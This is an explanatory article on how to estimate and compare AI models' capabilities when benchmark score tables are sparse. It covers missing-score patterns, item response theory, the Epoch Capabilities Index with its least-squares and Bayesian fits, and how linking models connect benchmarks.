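# Estimating an AI model's capability from a few benchmark scores when models were tested on different benchmarks

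## Benchmark scores and the gaps in the record

AI developers and outside researchers measure what a model can do mainly by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. GPQA Diamond, one of the most widely used benchmarks, has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes a test suite.

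A score table has one row per model and one column per benchmark. Most of its cells are empty because nobody has run that model on that benchmark or nobody has published the result. The overlap of two models is the set of benchmarks both were tested on, and the overlap of two benchmarks is the set of models tested on both. Two recent models often have an overlap of one benchmark or none, so anyone who wants to know which is better has to estimate it rather than read it directly from the published scores.

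People want different things from such an estimate. A researcher deciding whether to pay for a test run wants to predict a missing score, such as a model's result on SWE-bench Verified. Someone studying AI progress over several years wants a capability estimate, a single number that places every model on a common scale, whichever benchmarks each was tested on. Others want to predict a result on a different kind of measure, most often the time horizon published by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time people typically need for the task, not the time the model takes. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people about two hours.

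It matters which of these targets a method predicts, partly because they differ in how a prediction can be checked. Checking a predicted score is easy, though running the benchmark costs money. METR can likewise measure a time horizon to check a prediction of it. No test gives a capability estimate as its result, so researchers can only check whether the estimate helps predict other results. The targets also overlap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects scores, includes METR's time horizons among the 59 benchmarks behind its own capability scale, so a forecast of a time horizon from that scale may already be based partly on the time horizon itself.

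### How empty the table is

Two Microsoft researchers, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), made the most thorough public count of benchmark scores in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They started with a handful of well-known recent models and read every official document about each one. These documents usually quote a few competitors' scores, so the researchers added those models to the list and repeated the process until they found no new ones. Then they filled what gaps they could from public leaderboards. By May 2026 they had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with scores for 4,493 of the 59,408 possible model-benchmark pairs.

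To get a denser set of scores, they merged near-duplicate entries and dropped every model with fewer than 15 scores and every benchmark with fewer than 8 models. An August 2026 update applied the same minimums to a larger collection.

| Score table | Models | Benchmarks | Scores | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, unfiltered | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| May 2026, filtered | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
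| August 2026, unfiltered | 283 | 712 | 8,713 | 4.3% |
| August 2026, filtered | 129 | 253 | 4,905 | 15.0% |

The filter removed more than half of the models and more than half of the benchmarks, and over three quarters of the remaining table was still blank. Requiring at least 15 scores per model and 16 models per benchmark shrinks the May table to 53 models and 53 benchmarks, and it is still more than half blank. Raising the minimum to 20 scores per model leaves no data at all.

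More collecting does not cure this. Between May and August the number of scores nearly doubled, but the number of benchmarks more than doubled and the number of models grew by half, so the share of filled cells fell. (Some of the growth may come from a wider search rather than from new benchmarks, but the effect on the table is the same.)

The gaps are also far from random. Well-known models have scores on well-known benchmarks, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the part of their table for lesser-known models and benchmarks as almost entirely empty. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines how this pattern arises, using the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The announcements include 231 different benchmarks, of which 63.2% were used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one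 release. The most common benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the releases, and the tenth most common in about a quarter. These figures probably make the overlap look somewhat smaller than it is, because the study covers press releases and company blogs but not the longer technical documents, where developers often report more scores.

### Why the cells stay empty

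Cost explains much of the missing data. Many newer benchmarks test agents, meaning models that work through a task in many steps, reading files and running programs, and each step costs money. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites measured costs of several hundred dollars for one pass of one model through SWE-bench Verified, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive model on SWE-bench Multimodal, a related benchmark that includes images. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which introduces a test of how well models operate a computer, ran each model only once, following the earlier OSWorld benchmark, on which a run can cost thousands of dollars per model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking had stayed level or risen, even though the price of reaching a given level of performance had fallen dramatically.

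Scores are also missing because benchmarks often come out after a model's release. Of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in the 2025 announcements, 28.1% had come out that same year. An older model gets a score on a newer benchmark only if somebody goes back and runs it, and there is little reason to spend money on a model that people have stopped using.

Benchmarks eventually become too easy. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models from one another. In their study, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Akhtar and colleagues found that age was a strong predictor of saturation. The saturation rate was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old, compared with 42.9% among those less than two years old.

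Developers of the strongest models then stop reporting the saturated test, while developers of weaker models continue, so the two groups no longer have that test in common. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) had this problem. The Indian models had their best results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge from 2020, and on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Neither GPT-5.6 nor Claude Opus 5 had a reported score on either test. A score that is missing because the test is saturated is not evidence of weakness, but the same study notes that developers may also omit scores for strategic reasons. A score withheld because it was bad would be evidence of weakness.

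Some results are not available yet. Independent evaluators often reach an open model (one whose files anyone can download) through a hosting company. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that these hosts return errors or cut answers short, and that they did noticeably worse with a new model, GLM-4.6, than with the established Qwen3. Evaluators have to try one host after another until they can reproduce a known score. A new model therefore has the fewest scores in the weeks after release, when the most people want to compare it with other models.

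### One name, several tests

Even when two models both have scores under the same benchmark name, those scores may not be comparable. The models may have had different tools, such as web search, or different reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The test software may also differ. This program gives the model the tasks and marks the answers, and for an agent it also supplies the tools and working instructions.

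Zeng and Papailiopoulos roughly estimate that repeat runs with identical instructions can differ by 1 to 3 points, because models generate text partly at random, and that a change of test software can shift a score by more than 5. Epoch AI reports larger shifts on SWE-bench Verified, where changing only the agent software moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a project to collect evaluation results in one format, gives the older example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, whose published MMLU scores included both 63.7 and 48.8 because the test software differed.

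This seems to be only a small worry now for plain question-and-answer tests. When Epoch AI varied the instructions and the randomness setting for one model on GPQA Diamond, its scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for a test where each question is worth half a percentage point. Epoch AI also found that most developers' own GPQA scores agree closely with its independent runs. There are exceptions, such as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65% while Epoch AI got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Agent benchmarks, which developers increasingly report, are a bigger worry.

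Readers could correct for different settings if people recorded them, but mostly they don't. In the collection that Batzner and colleagues assembled, only 23% of records include the randomness setting, averaged over the 31 formats they found in use. Anyone who compiles a score table has to choose a rule for which score to use. Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep one configuration per model, typically the one the developer puts forward. Epoch AI takes the highest score a model has achieved under any setting. Both rules are reasonable, but they can give different scores for the same model and benchmark. A gap of two or three points between scores from different places is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

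### Why a simple average fails

Suppose that model A has taken only an easy benchmark, E, and model B has taken only a hard one, H.

| | Benchmark E (easy) | Benchmark H (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | no score |
| Model B | no score | 38% |

Averaging whatever scores each model has can rank the models wrongly, because the averages also reflect how hard the tests were. A has only its 73% on E, and B has only its 38% on H, so A ranks first. Those two scores are consistent with either model being stronger. If B would have scored 90% on E and A 15% on H, the full averages would be 64 for B and 44 for A. If B would have scored 65% on E and A 45% on H, A would lead, 59 to 51.5.

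A model's average can also change when new results come in, even though the model is the same. In the story where B is stronger, A's average drops from 73 to 44 when somebody runs A on H. A developer could therefore keep a high average by avoiding hard tests.

One fix is to compare each score with the average for its own benchmark. If the models that took E averaged 60% and those that took H averaged 45%, A is 13 points above its group's average and B is 7 below, so A still ranks higher. This helps only if the two groups of models are similarly capable, and often they aren't. If the developers of weaker models skip H because they expect to do badly, B is compared with a stronger group than A is, and B could easily be the more capable model despite scoring below its group's average.

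Scores are also hard to compare because benchmarks use different scales. Guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options but zero on many coding tests. Some columns don't contain percentages. Microsoft's *benchpress score matrix*, the public list that accompanies the table, includes a chess-style rating for competitive programming and a simulated business whose score is its bank balance in dollars.

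A more cautious approach is to compare two models only on benchmarks that both were tested on. The tasks are then the same for both, so differences in test difficulty can't favour either model, though differences in settings still can. A and B have no benchmark in common, so they can't be compared this way, and their two scores alone don't justify a comparison.

Applying the rule to the whole record, though, discards nearly all the scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched their filtered table for the largest groups of models with no missing scores on a shared set of benchmarks. They found 42 models that share 4 benchmarks, but only 11 that share 7 and 6 that share 13. Even a shared benchmark can't distinguish two models if it is far too hard or far too easy for both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2,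 which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much more capable.

Comparing A and B only on the benchmarks they share also discards indirect evidence. If a third model, C, was tested on both E and H, its two scores are evidence of how much harder H is, and so of how B's 38% compares with A's 73%. A common capability scale depends on models like C.

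## One capability scale for all models and benchmarks

Exam boards have the same problem when they compare students who took exams of different difficulty. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, solves it by placing each student's ability and the difficulty of each question (or "item") on one scale. The chance of a right answer depends on how far the ability is above or below the difficulty, and it is 50% when the two are equal. Many versions also give each question a slope, because some questions separate strong students from weak ones more sharply than others.

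Once examiners know how hard the questions are, they can estimate a student's ability from almost any selection of them. Similarly, chess players and puzzles both have ratings, so results on puzzles with known ratings are enough to rate a new player.

Ho and colleagues applied this idea to AI, with models in place of students and whole benchmarks in place of questions. Epoch AI maintains an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both give each model a single capability estimate. The researchers chose one number for simplicity, although they knew that models are better at some kinds of work than others.

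### The formula

The 2025 paper and the ECI use the same equation:

expected score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each model has a single capability across all benchmarks, and each benchmark has a single difficulty and slope across all models. If a benchmark's slope is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The expected score is 73% for a model 10 points above the difficulty, 88% at 20 points above and 95% at 30 points above. At 10, 20 and 30 points below the difficulty, it is 27%, 12% and 5%.

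Ho and colleagues chose an S-curve to relate scores to capability. They started from the simplest assumption, that a score rises in a straight line with capability, and expected the line to flatten gradually as scores approach their limits of 0% and 100%. Earlier research had also found that benchmark scores roughly follow an S-curve as developers train models with more computing power.

The slope mostly reflects how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a small gain in capability can take a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, so the curve is steep. A mix of easy and hard tasks gives a shallow curve, because the same gain lets the model solve only a few more tasks.

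Raw percentages need two corrections before they go into the equation. A score that guessing would reach, such as 25% on a four-option test, should count as zero. If some of a benchmark's answers are wrong, no model can reach 100%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which lists what goes into the ECI, describes how the organisation rescales scores so that guessing becomes 0 and the best achievable score becomes 1. A raw 70% on a four-option test becomes 60%, since (70 − 25) / 75 = 0.6. The correction for errors can be larger. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% on its three easier tiers, so a raw 40% there becomes about 70%.

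### From a score to a capability

Turning the equation around gives the capability that a score implies:

capability = difficulty + logit(score) / slope

The logit, ln(s / (1 − s)), reverses the sigmoid. It is zero for a score of 50%, positive above that and negative below.

In the earlier example, model A scored 73% on the easy benchmark E, and model B scored 38% on the hard benchmark H. Suppose E has a difficulty of 130 and H has a difficulty of 155, both have a slope of 0.1, and the scores are already corrected for guessing.

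- For A, logit(0.73) is about 0.99. Dividing by 0.1 gives 9.9, so A's capability is about 140.
- For B, logit(0.38) is about −0.49. Dividing by 0.1 gives −4.9, so B's capability is about 150.

B is therefore about 10 points stronger, although its score is 35 percentage points lower. We can estimate the two missing scores from the same numbers. A model at 150 should get about 88% on E, and a model at 140 should get about 18% on H.

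Whether A or B ranks higher depends on the difficulties of E and H. With these slopes, B ranks higher only if H is at least 15 points harder than E. If H's difficulty were 140 instead of 155, B's capability would be about 135 and A would rank higher. The evidence for the difference in difficulty has to come from models like C, which took both benchmarks.

### What the slope changes

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. In WeirdML, models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, and ARC-AGI is a set of abstract visual puzzles.

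| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

As capability rises from 140 to 150, a model's expected score rises by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI is better for telling apart two models in that range. An unlucky run that takes 5 percentage points off a model's score near the middle of the curve lowers its estimated capability by about 1 point on ARC-AGI and about 2.5 on WeirdML. But ARC-AGI is useful over a much narrower range. A model at 170 would score close to 99% on ARC-AGI and about 88% on WeirdML, so WeirdML would still have some room to measure a better model.

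The slope, and any error in estimating it, matters most for scores far from 50%. A model that scores 50% on either ARC-AGI or WeirdML gets an estimate of 145.4, but a model that scores 90% gets about 156 from ARC-AGI and about 173 from WeirdML.

Small changes in a very high or very low score also have a large effect on the capability estimate. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, an improvement from 50% to 53% is worth 1.2 capability points, while an improvement from 95% to 98% is worth 9.5. Zeng and Papailiopoulos expect repeat runs of the same model to differ by at least three percentage points. A nearly perfect score therefore shows that a model is well above a benchmark's difficulty but gives little idea of how far.

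### Fitting every number at once

The difficulties and slopes were given in the example, but in practice a computer has to estimate them together with the capabilities, using only the scores.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They had to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, or 255 unknowns in all. Their program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, which predicts 50% for every score. It then used least squares, a standard method, to adjust all the numbers together and make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. The program raises a model's capability when the model scores higher than predicted, and raises a benchmark's difficulty when models score lower than predicted on it. Raising a benchmark's difficulty in turn raises the capability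 estimates of the models that took it. The program stops when no further change improves the fit, usually within a few seconds. A small penalty on large values makes the program less likely to choose extreme numbers to match a handful of scores.

The program's inputs did not include a model's release date, developer or training compute. Estimated capability still rose steadily with release date, and this can't be the result of an assumption that newer models are better. That makes the results more useful for studying progress.

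Difficulty estimates are less certain for the hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on a new, hard test, so most of its scores fall on the flat bottom part of the curve, where a wide range of difficulties fit the scores about equally well. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

### Where zero is and how big a point is

The equation uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change any predicted score. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't either. The data therefore can't determine where zero is or how big one point is. Researchers have to choose both, much as the makers of the Celsius scale used the freezing and boiling points of water to set them.

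In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues fixed the scale with one benchmark, setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated capability was 1.81 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The ECI instead fixes its scale with two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The gap between these models is 0.84 on the paper's scale and 20 on the ECI, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points. The paper's value for OpenAI's o3 converts to 146.7. Epoch AI published 147.1 for o3 in an analysis of data from September 2026, so the two fits agree closely on this model despite using different data.

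The ratio of two models' ECI values is meaningless because it depends on the choice of scale. GPT-5's value is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the ECI scale and 46% higher on the WinoGrande scale, and neither figure is more correct. The ratio of two gaps between models is the same on both scales, provided both scales come from the same fit. If one pair of models is twice as far apart as another pair on the ECI scale, it is also twice as far apart on the WinoGrande scale.

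Two models have fixed values, so if a new score makes GPT-5 look better relative to the rest, GPT-5 stays at 150 and the values of the models that aren't fixed change instead. Those values can also change when Epoch AI adds scores for other models, because it fits all the models together. Answering questions about *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the 2025 launch post, Epoch AI's team said its rough plan was to keep the values of 130 and 150 when it added new benchmarks. The organisation has since left open the possibility of revisiting them.

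### From one best answer to a range

The least-squares fit gave one best value for each model. Epoch AI has since switched the ECI to Bayesian modelling, which estimates how plausible each possible value is, given the scores. The switch seems to have happened in autumn 2026, because the analysis of September data still used an older method of calculating uncertainty.

| | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Present ECI |
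|---|---|---|
| Method | Least squares | Bayesian |
| Random variation in scores | Treated as equal for all benchmarks | Estimated for each benchmark |
| Result for each model | One best value | An average and a 90% interval |
| Minimum for including a model | Scores on 4 benchmarks | 4 scores between 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Fixed points | WinoGrande at 0, with a slope of 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, GPT-5 at 150 |

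A Bayesian fit needs an explicit assumption about how actual scores scatter around expected ones. Epoch AI uses the beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. The more familiar bell curve would give some probability to scores below 0% or above 100%. Each benchmark gets its own noise level, which is the standard deviation of its scores when the expected score is 50%. For any other expected score m, the spread is:

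standard deviation = 2 × noise level × √(m × (1 − m))

If a benchmark's noise level is 10 percentage points, the spread is 10 points around an expected score of 50%, 6 points around 90% and 2 points around 99%. This is sensible, because a model that should get nearly everything right has little room to vary. (The beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first moves such scores to 0.001 or 0.999.)

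The least-squares fit gives a 10-point error the same weight whether the benchmark is reliable or erratic. The Bayesian fit lets the noise level vary by benchmark, so when a benchmark's scores are scattered widely around its curve, each of them has less effect on the capability estimates.

The program then draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels, drawing more plausible sets more often. It converts each set to the ECI scale by setting the two reference models to 130 and 150. A model's published ECI is its average over these sets, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, the model's capability has a 90% probability of being inside that interval. The two reference models have no interval because their values are fixed, and every other model's interval describes its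 position relative to them.

Bayesian fits also start from assumptions about which values are likely. For capability and difficulty, Epoch AI treats all values over a wide range as equally likely, so the scores determine the estimates. For slopes and noise levels, the program uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much these usually vary. A benchmark with only a few scores then gets a fairly typical slope unless its scores clearly support a different one.

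Before the switch, Epoch AI estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means picking scores at random from the table, with repeats allowed, and refitting many times. The September 2026 analysis used 500 refits. It put Claude Opus 5 at 161.6, with a 90% interval from 158.9 to 164.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, with an interval from 158.7 to 164.4. The half-point gap between the estimates is no reason to prefer either model, since each interval is about 6 points wide. Early and obscure models can have far wider intervals, such as 33 to 72 for a small version of StableLM from 2023.

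Neither kind of interval accounts for the possibility that the equation is wrong. A model that is excellent at coding and poor at everything else could have a narrow interval around a number that doesn't describe its coding or its other abilities well.

The rule for including a model has become stricter too. A model used to need scores on any four benchmarks, including saturated ones. Now at least four of its scores must be between 0.1 and 0.9 after the corrections, the range where scores are most informative about capability. A model that qualifies keeps its other scores as well. In September 2026, under the older rule, the ECI covered 264 models and drew on 59 benchmarks. The number of models may have fallen since, because some that had four scores will not have four in the middle range. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, and takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and for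 14, mostly older tests, from developers' reports.

### How well the curve fits

Ho and colleagues tested their version by cross-validation. They divided the scores into ten parts, hid one part at a time, fitted the equation to the other nine and predicted the hidden scores. The predictions had an R² of 0.86, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the overall average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points, compared with about 27 for guessing the average.

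That is good for such a simple equation, but part of the success is easy to achieve, because anyone who knows that FrontierMath is hard and WinoGrande is easy can already do much better than guessing one average for everything. Predicting which models will do better on the same benchmark is harder. The researchers also calculated R² separately for each benchmark, and it averaged 0.71 for those with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These lower figures seem to come from scores already used in the fit, so they probably overstate the method's accuracy somewhat.

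An error of 10 points is large enough to matter when a model has only one score. If A's 73% was 10 points lower than its capability would normally produce, and B's 38% was 10 points higher, both models would have a capability of about 146 and B would no longer be ahead. Cross-validation doesn't really test this situation, because the models in the paper had about seven scores each on average, and hiding a tenth of the table usually left plenty of evidence about each model.

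The estimated long-run trend in capability depended little on which benchmarks were included. Ho and colleagues refitted the equation 100 times, each time leaving out a random group of benchmarks. The median estimate of the best models' improvement was 0.54 units a year on the WinoGrande scale, compared with 0.55 when all the benchmarks were included, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. Estimates for individual models can change more than the trend does.

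### Whole benchmarks instead of single questions

Standard item response theory uses whether a model answered each question correctly. Ho and colleagues used only each model's overall percentage on a benchmark, so the about 16,000 questions in MMLU became one number per model. They did this because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks, and requiring them would have left far fewer benchmarks to connect.

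One drawback of this is that the weight given to a set of questions depends on how many scores they are divided into. If someone splits a benchmark at random into two halves of similar difficulty and reports a score for each, the same questions and answers have about twice as much influence, because they now contribute two scores to the fit instead of one. For example, if a model's score on one benchmark implies a capability of 140 and its score on another implies 150, the estimate will be around 145, assuming similar slopes and noise and scores near 50%. Splitting the second benchmark in two raises the estimate to about 147.

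The Bayesian version doesn't remove this problem, since it still treats the two halves as separate evidence. *Included benchmarks* lists several related benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, or the easier and harder tiers of FrontierMath. Separate entries are reasonable when the tests differ a lot in difficulty, but related tests tend to reward the same strengths, so a model with those strengths benefits each time. Epoch AI prevents one kind of double counting by using only the newer score when a model has scores on both the old and corrected versions of a FrontierMath benchmark.

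The problem comes from the data, so it also affects other people who build on the same scores. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent reconstruction published by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, also uses beta-distributed noise and lists benchmark-level scores among its limitations. Its values differ somewhat from Epoch AI's even when it gives each model a single number. It uses a different list of benchmarks, includes human test-takers, and treats each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model, while Epoch AI takes the best score from any setting.

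### Are all steps the same size?

The ECI scale has equal steps in the sense that, on any one benchmark, a gain of 10 points always multiplies the odds of success (the expected share of successes divided by the share of failures) by the same factor. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that factor is 2.7, whether the model goes from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. The factor is 2.2 for WeirdML and 8.2 for ARC-AGI.

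The objection is that these equal steps come from the choice of curve. Scores can show that one model does better than another, but turning them into distances requires a rule, and the sigmoid is only one possible rule. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. Its cross-validated R² was 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the sigmoid, so the two fit almost equally well. But on the straight line, going from 50% to 73% is as big a step as going from 73% to 96%, while on the sigmoid the second step is more than twice as big as the first.

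The method also assumes that all benchmark curves have the same basic shape and differ only in position and steepness. It isn't obvious why this should hold for chess puzzles, science questions and long programming tasks alike. If each benchmark's curve could take any rising shape, one could stretch the top of the capability scale, squeeze the bottom, and redraw the curves so that they predict exactly the same scores. The data would then determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

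How much the choice of curve matters depends on the claim. Two models that are far apart should rank in the same order under any reasonable curve. The general rise over time should probably hold too, especially since a model near the top of one benchmark is often near the middle of a harder one, where the choice of curve matters less. Claims about the speed of progress depend more on the curve. Epoch AI found that the best models gained 14 ECI points a year after the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before they answer) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reading this as a doubling in pace assumes that a point at 155 represents as much improvement as a point at 125.

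Epoch AI accepts part of the objection. It explains in its *FAQ* that an ECI value is meaningful only in comparison with other models' values. It maintains that the scale is linear, so a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, but that other things people care about need not rise linearly with ECI. When the index came out, for example, a 5-point gain went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. This advice helps readers interpret the scores, but it doesn't answer the objection, because whether two jumps are equally impressive depends on the choice of curve.

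It is safer to read an ECI value as a set of expected benchmark scores, because those don't depend on whether the scale's steps are equal. Stretching the scale and redrawing the curves to match doesn't change any predicted score. Epoch AI converts ECI values to expected scores on three mathematics tests of very different difficulty. In the underlying data, GPT-4, with an ECI of about 126, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a competition-style test. GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath.

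The curve gives the average score for models at a given ECI, though, and individual models can score far from it. In the same data, Claude Opus 4.1 and o3-mini, each at one reasoning setting, both had an ECI of 138.6, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40% on OTIS Mock AIME and o3-mini scored 64%.

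## Shared benchmarks and what happens when there is only one

Models A and B were tested on different benchmarks, so comparing them requires scores from other models. It helps to draw the score table as a network, with a dot for each model and benchmark, and a line from a model to a benchmark for each score. If a path connects two models, the scores along it give an estimate of the difference in their capabilities.

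Sometimes no path connects two parts of the network. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for software that fits similar scales to exam results, explains that adding the same number of points to every capability and difficulty in one part then leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. The data therefore can't fix that part's position relative to the rest, though comparisons within each part are as good as before. The software still reports a value for everyone, but those values are only one of infinitely many solutions that fit equally well.

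*Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* (Linacre, 2013) gives an example in which two people answer questions 1 and 2, two other people answer questions 3 and 4, and each person gets one question right. Their equal scores mean equal ability only if questions 3 and 4 are as hard as questions 1 and 2, and the data can't show whether they are.

When no path connects two tests, an assumption can still make their scores comparable. An exam board that assigned people to tests at random can assume that the groups have the same average ability, so any difference in their scores reflects the difficulty of the tests. Eggen and Verhelst (2011), in *Item calibration in incomplete testing designs*, cite a 1989 result by Glas that a common distribution of ability is enough to put unlinked tests on one scale. The board can instead assume that the tests are equally hard.

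Neither assumption suits AI models, because the stronger ones tend to get the harder tests. Assuming that E and H are equally hard, for example, would put A 15 points ahead of B.

A fitting program can hide the problem. In the least-squares fit that Ho and colleagues used, the penalty on large values would determine the position of an unconnected part of the network by pulling its values towards zero. The present ECI treats a wide range of capabilities as equally likely, so it should give an unconnected model a very wide interval, which makes the problem easier to see.

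A table can be connected with few scores if they are scattered at random. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) studies the simplest item response model, in which all questions have the same slope. The model's maximum likelihood estimates approach the true values in a large table if the share of filled cells is at least a constant times ln(r)/r, where r is the smaller of the number of people and the number of questions. For the May 2026 table of 188 models and 316 benchmarks, ln(r)/r is 2.8%, and 7.6% of the cells are filled. The result may still not apply to this table, because the constant has to be "sufficiently large" and the scores are not scattered at random.

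The well-known models are still connected, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos found 42 that share four benchmarks. But nearly two thirds of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements appeared in only one developer's releases. Such a benchmark can connect that developer's models to each other, but not to other developers' models unless someone else runs it.

### Connecting A and B through one model

Suppose that model C took both benchmarks and scored 82% on E and 27% on H. The network now has a path from A to B:

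A (73%) — E — (82%) C (27%) — H — (38%) B

With a slope of 0.1 on both benchmarks, C's 82% on E puts it 15.2 points above E's difficulty, and its 27% on H puts it 9.9 points below H's. H is therefore about 25 points harder than E, as in the earlier example, where E was at 130 and H at 155. With those difficulties, A is at about 140, C at 145 and B at 150.

Comparing the models in pairs gives the same answer. C is 5.2 points ahead of A on E, and B is 5.1 points ahead of C on H, so B is 10.3 points ahead of A. The benchmarks' difficulties cancel out because the two models in each pair took the same test.

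Suppose C had scored 32% on H instead of 27%. C would then be 7.5 points below H's difficulty, and the gap between the benchmarks would shrink to about 23 points. If E stayed at 130, B's estimate would fall by 2.4 points, although nothing about B had changed. Changing the test software can shift a score by five percentage points.

Every other model that had taken only H would also drop by 2.4 points. Their order would stay the same, so nobody looking only at those models would notice the error. When a single model or benchmark joins two groups, an error in its scores moves a whole group at once.

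These calculations assume the slopes are known, but C's two scores aren't enough to determine them. The example has seven unknowns (three capabilities, two difficulties and two slopes). Choosing the zero and unit of the scale removes two, which leaves five unknowns and only four scores. A program can therefore fit all four scores perfectly with any ratio between the slopes.

The table below keeps E's slope at 0.1 and varies H's slope. In the last column, C's score on H is 50% instead, which would make C stronger than B.

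| Slope of H | B's lead over A if C scores 27% on H | B's lead over A if C scores 50% on H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.3 | −4.6 |
| 0.1 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 7.7 | 2.8 |

If C scores 27% on H, B ranks above A whatever the slopes are, because B beat C on H and C beat A on E. The slopes affect only the size of B's lead. If C scores 50% on H, A and B are both weaker than C, and which of them is further behind depends on how many capability points a percentage point is worth on each test. A linking model whose capability lies between those of the two models is therefore much more useful than one that beats both or loses to both.

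A second linking model, D, could determine the ratio of the slopes. If C and D were 1 logit apart on E and 2 logits apart on H, H's slope would be twice E's. This works well only if C and D differ clearly in capability, since otherwise most of the difference between their scores could be noise.

The linking model's scores also can't be too extreme. If C had scored 98% on E and 2% on H, the implied gap between the benchmarks would be 78 points. If it had scored 99% and 1%, the gap would be 92, so a change of one percentage point on each test would move B's estimate by 14 points relative to A's. If C had scored 100% and 0%, the network would still have a path from A to B, but the scores would show only that H is much harder than E, not how much harder.

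### Two models with one benchmark in common

When two models share a benchmark, its difficulty doesn't affect the estimated capability gap between them, but its slope does. Suppose one model scores 70% and the other 60%, after any correction for guessing. Their logits are 0.85 and 0.41, a difference of 0.44. Dividing by the slope gives a capability gap of 4.4 points if the slope is 0.1, and 2.2 points if it is 0.2.

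The slopes in Epoch AI's example of two equally difficult benchmarks cover about this range. The same two scores would imply a capability gap of 5.5 points if they came from WeirdML and 2.1 points if they came from ARC-AGI. Estimating the slope requires other models' scores, so even a direct comparison depends on the rest of the table.

Part of the gap may be luck, because a benchmark's questions are a sample of those its makers could have written, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. With 198 questions, as on GPQA Diamond, the 10-percentage-point difference in scores has a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points. At a slope of 0.1, the capability gap of 4.4 points has a standard error of 2.1, so a 95% range runs from near zero to almost 9. On a 30-question test, the same difference in scores would be only three right answers, and the standard error of the capability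 gap would be 5.5 points, which is larger than the gap.

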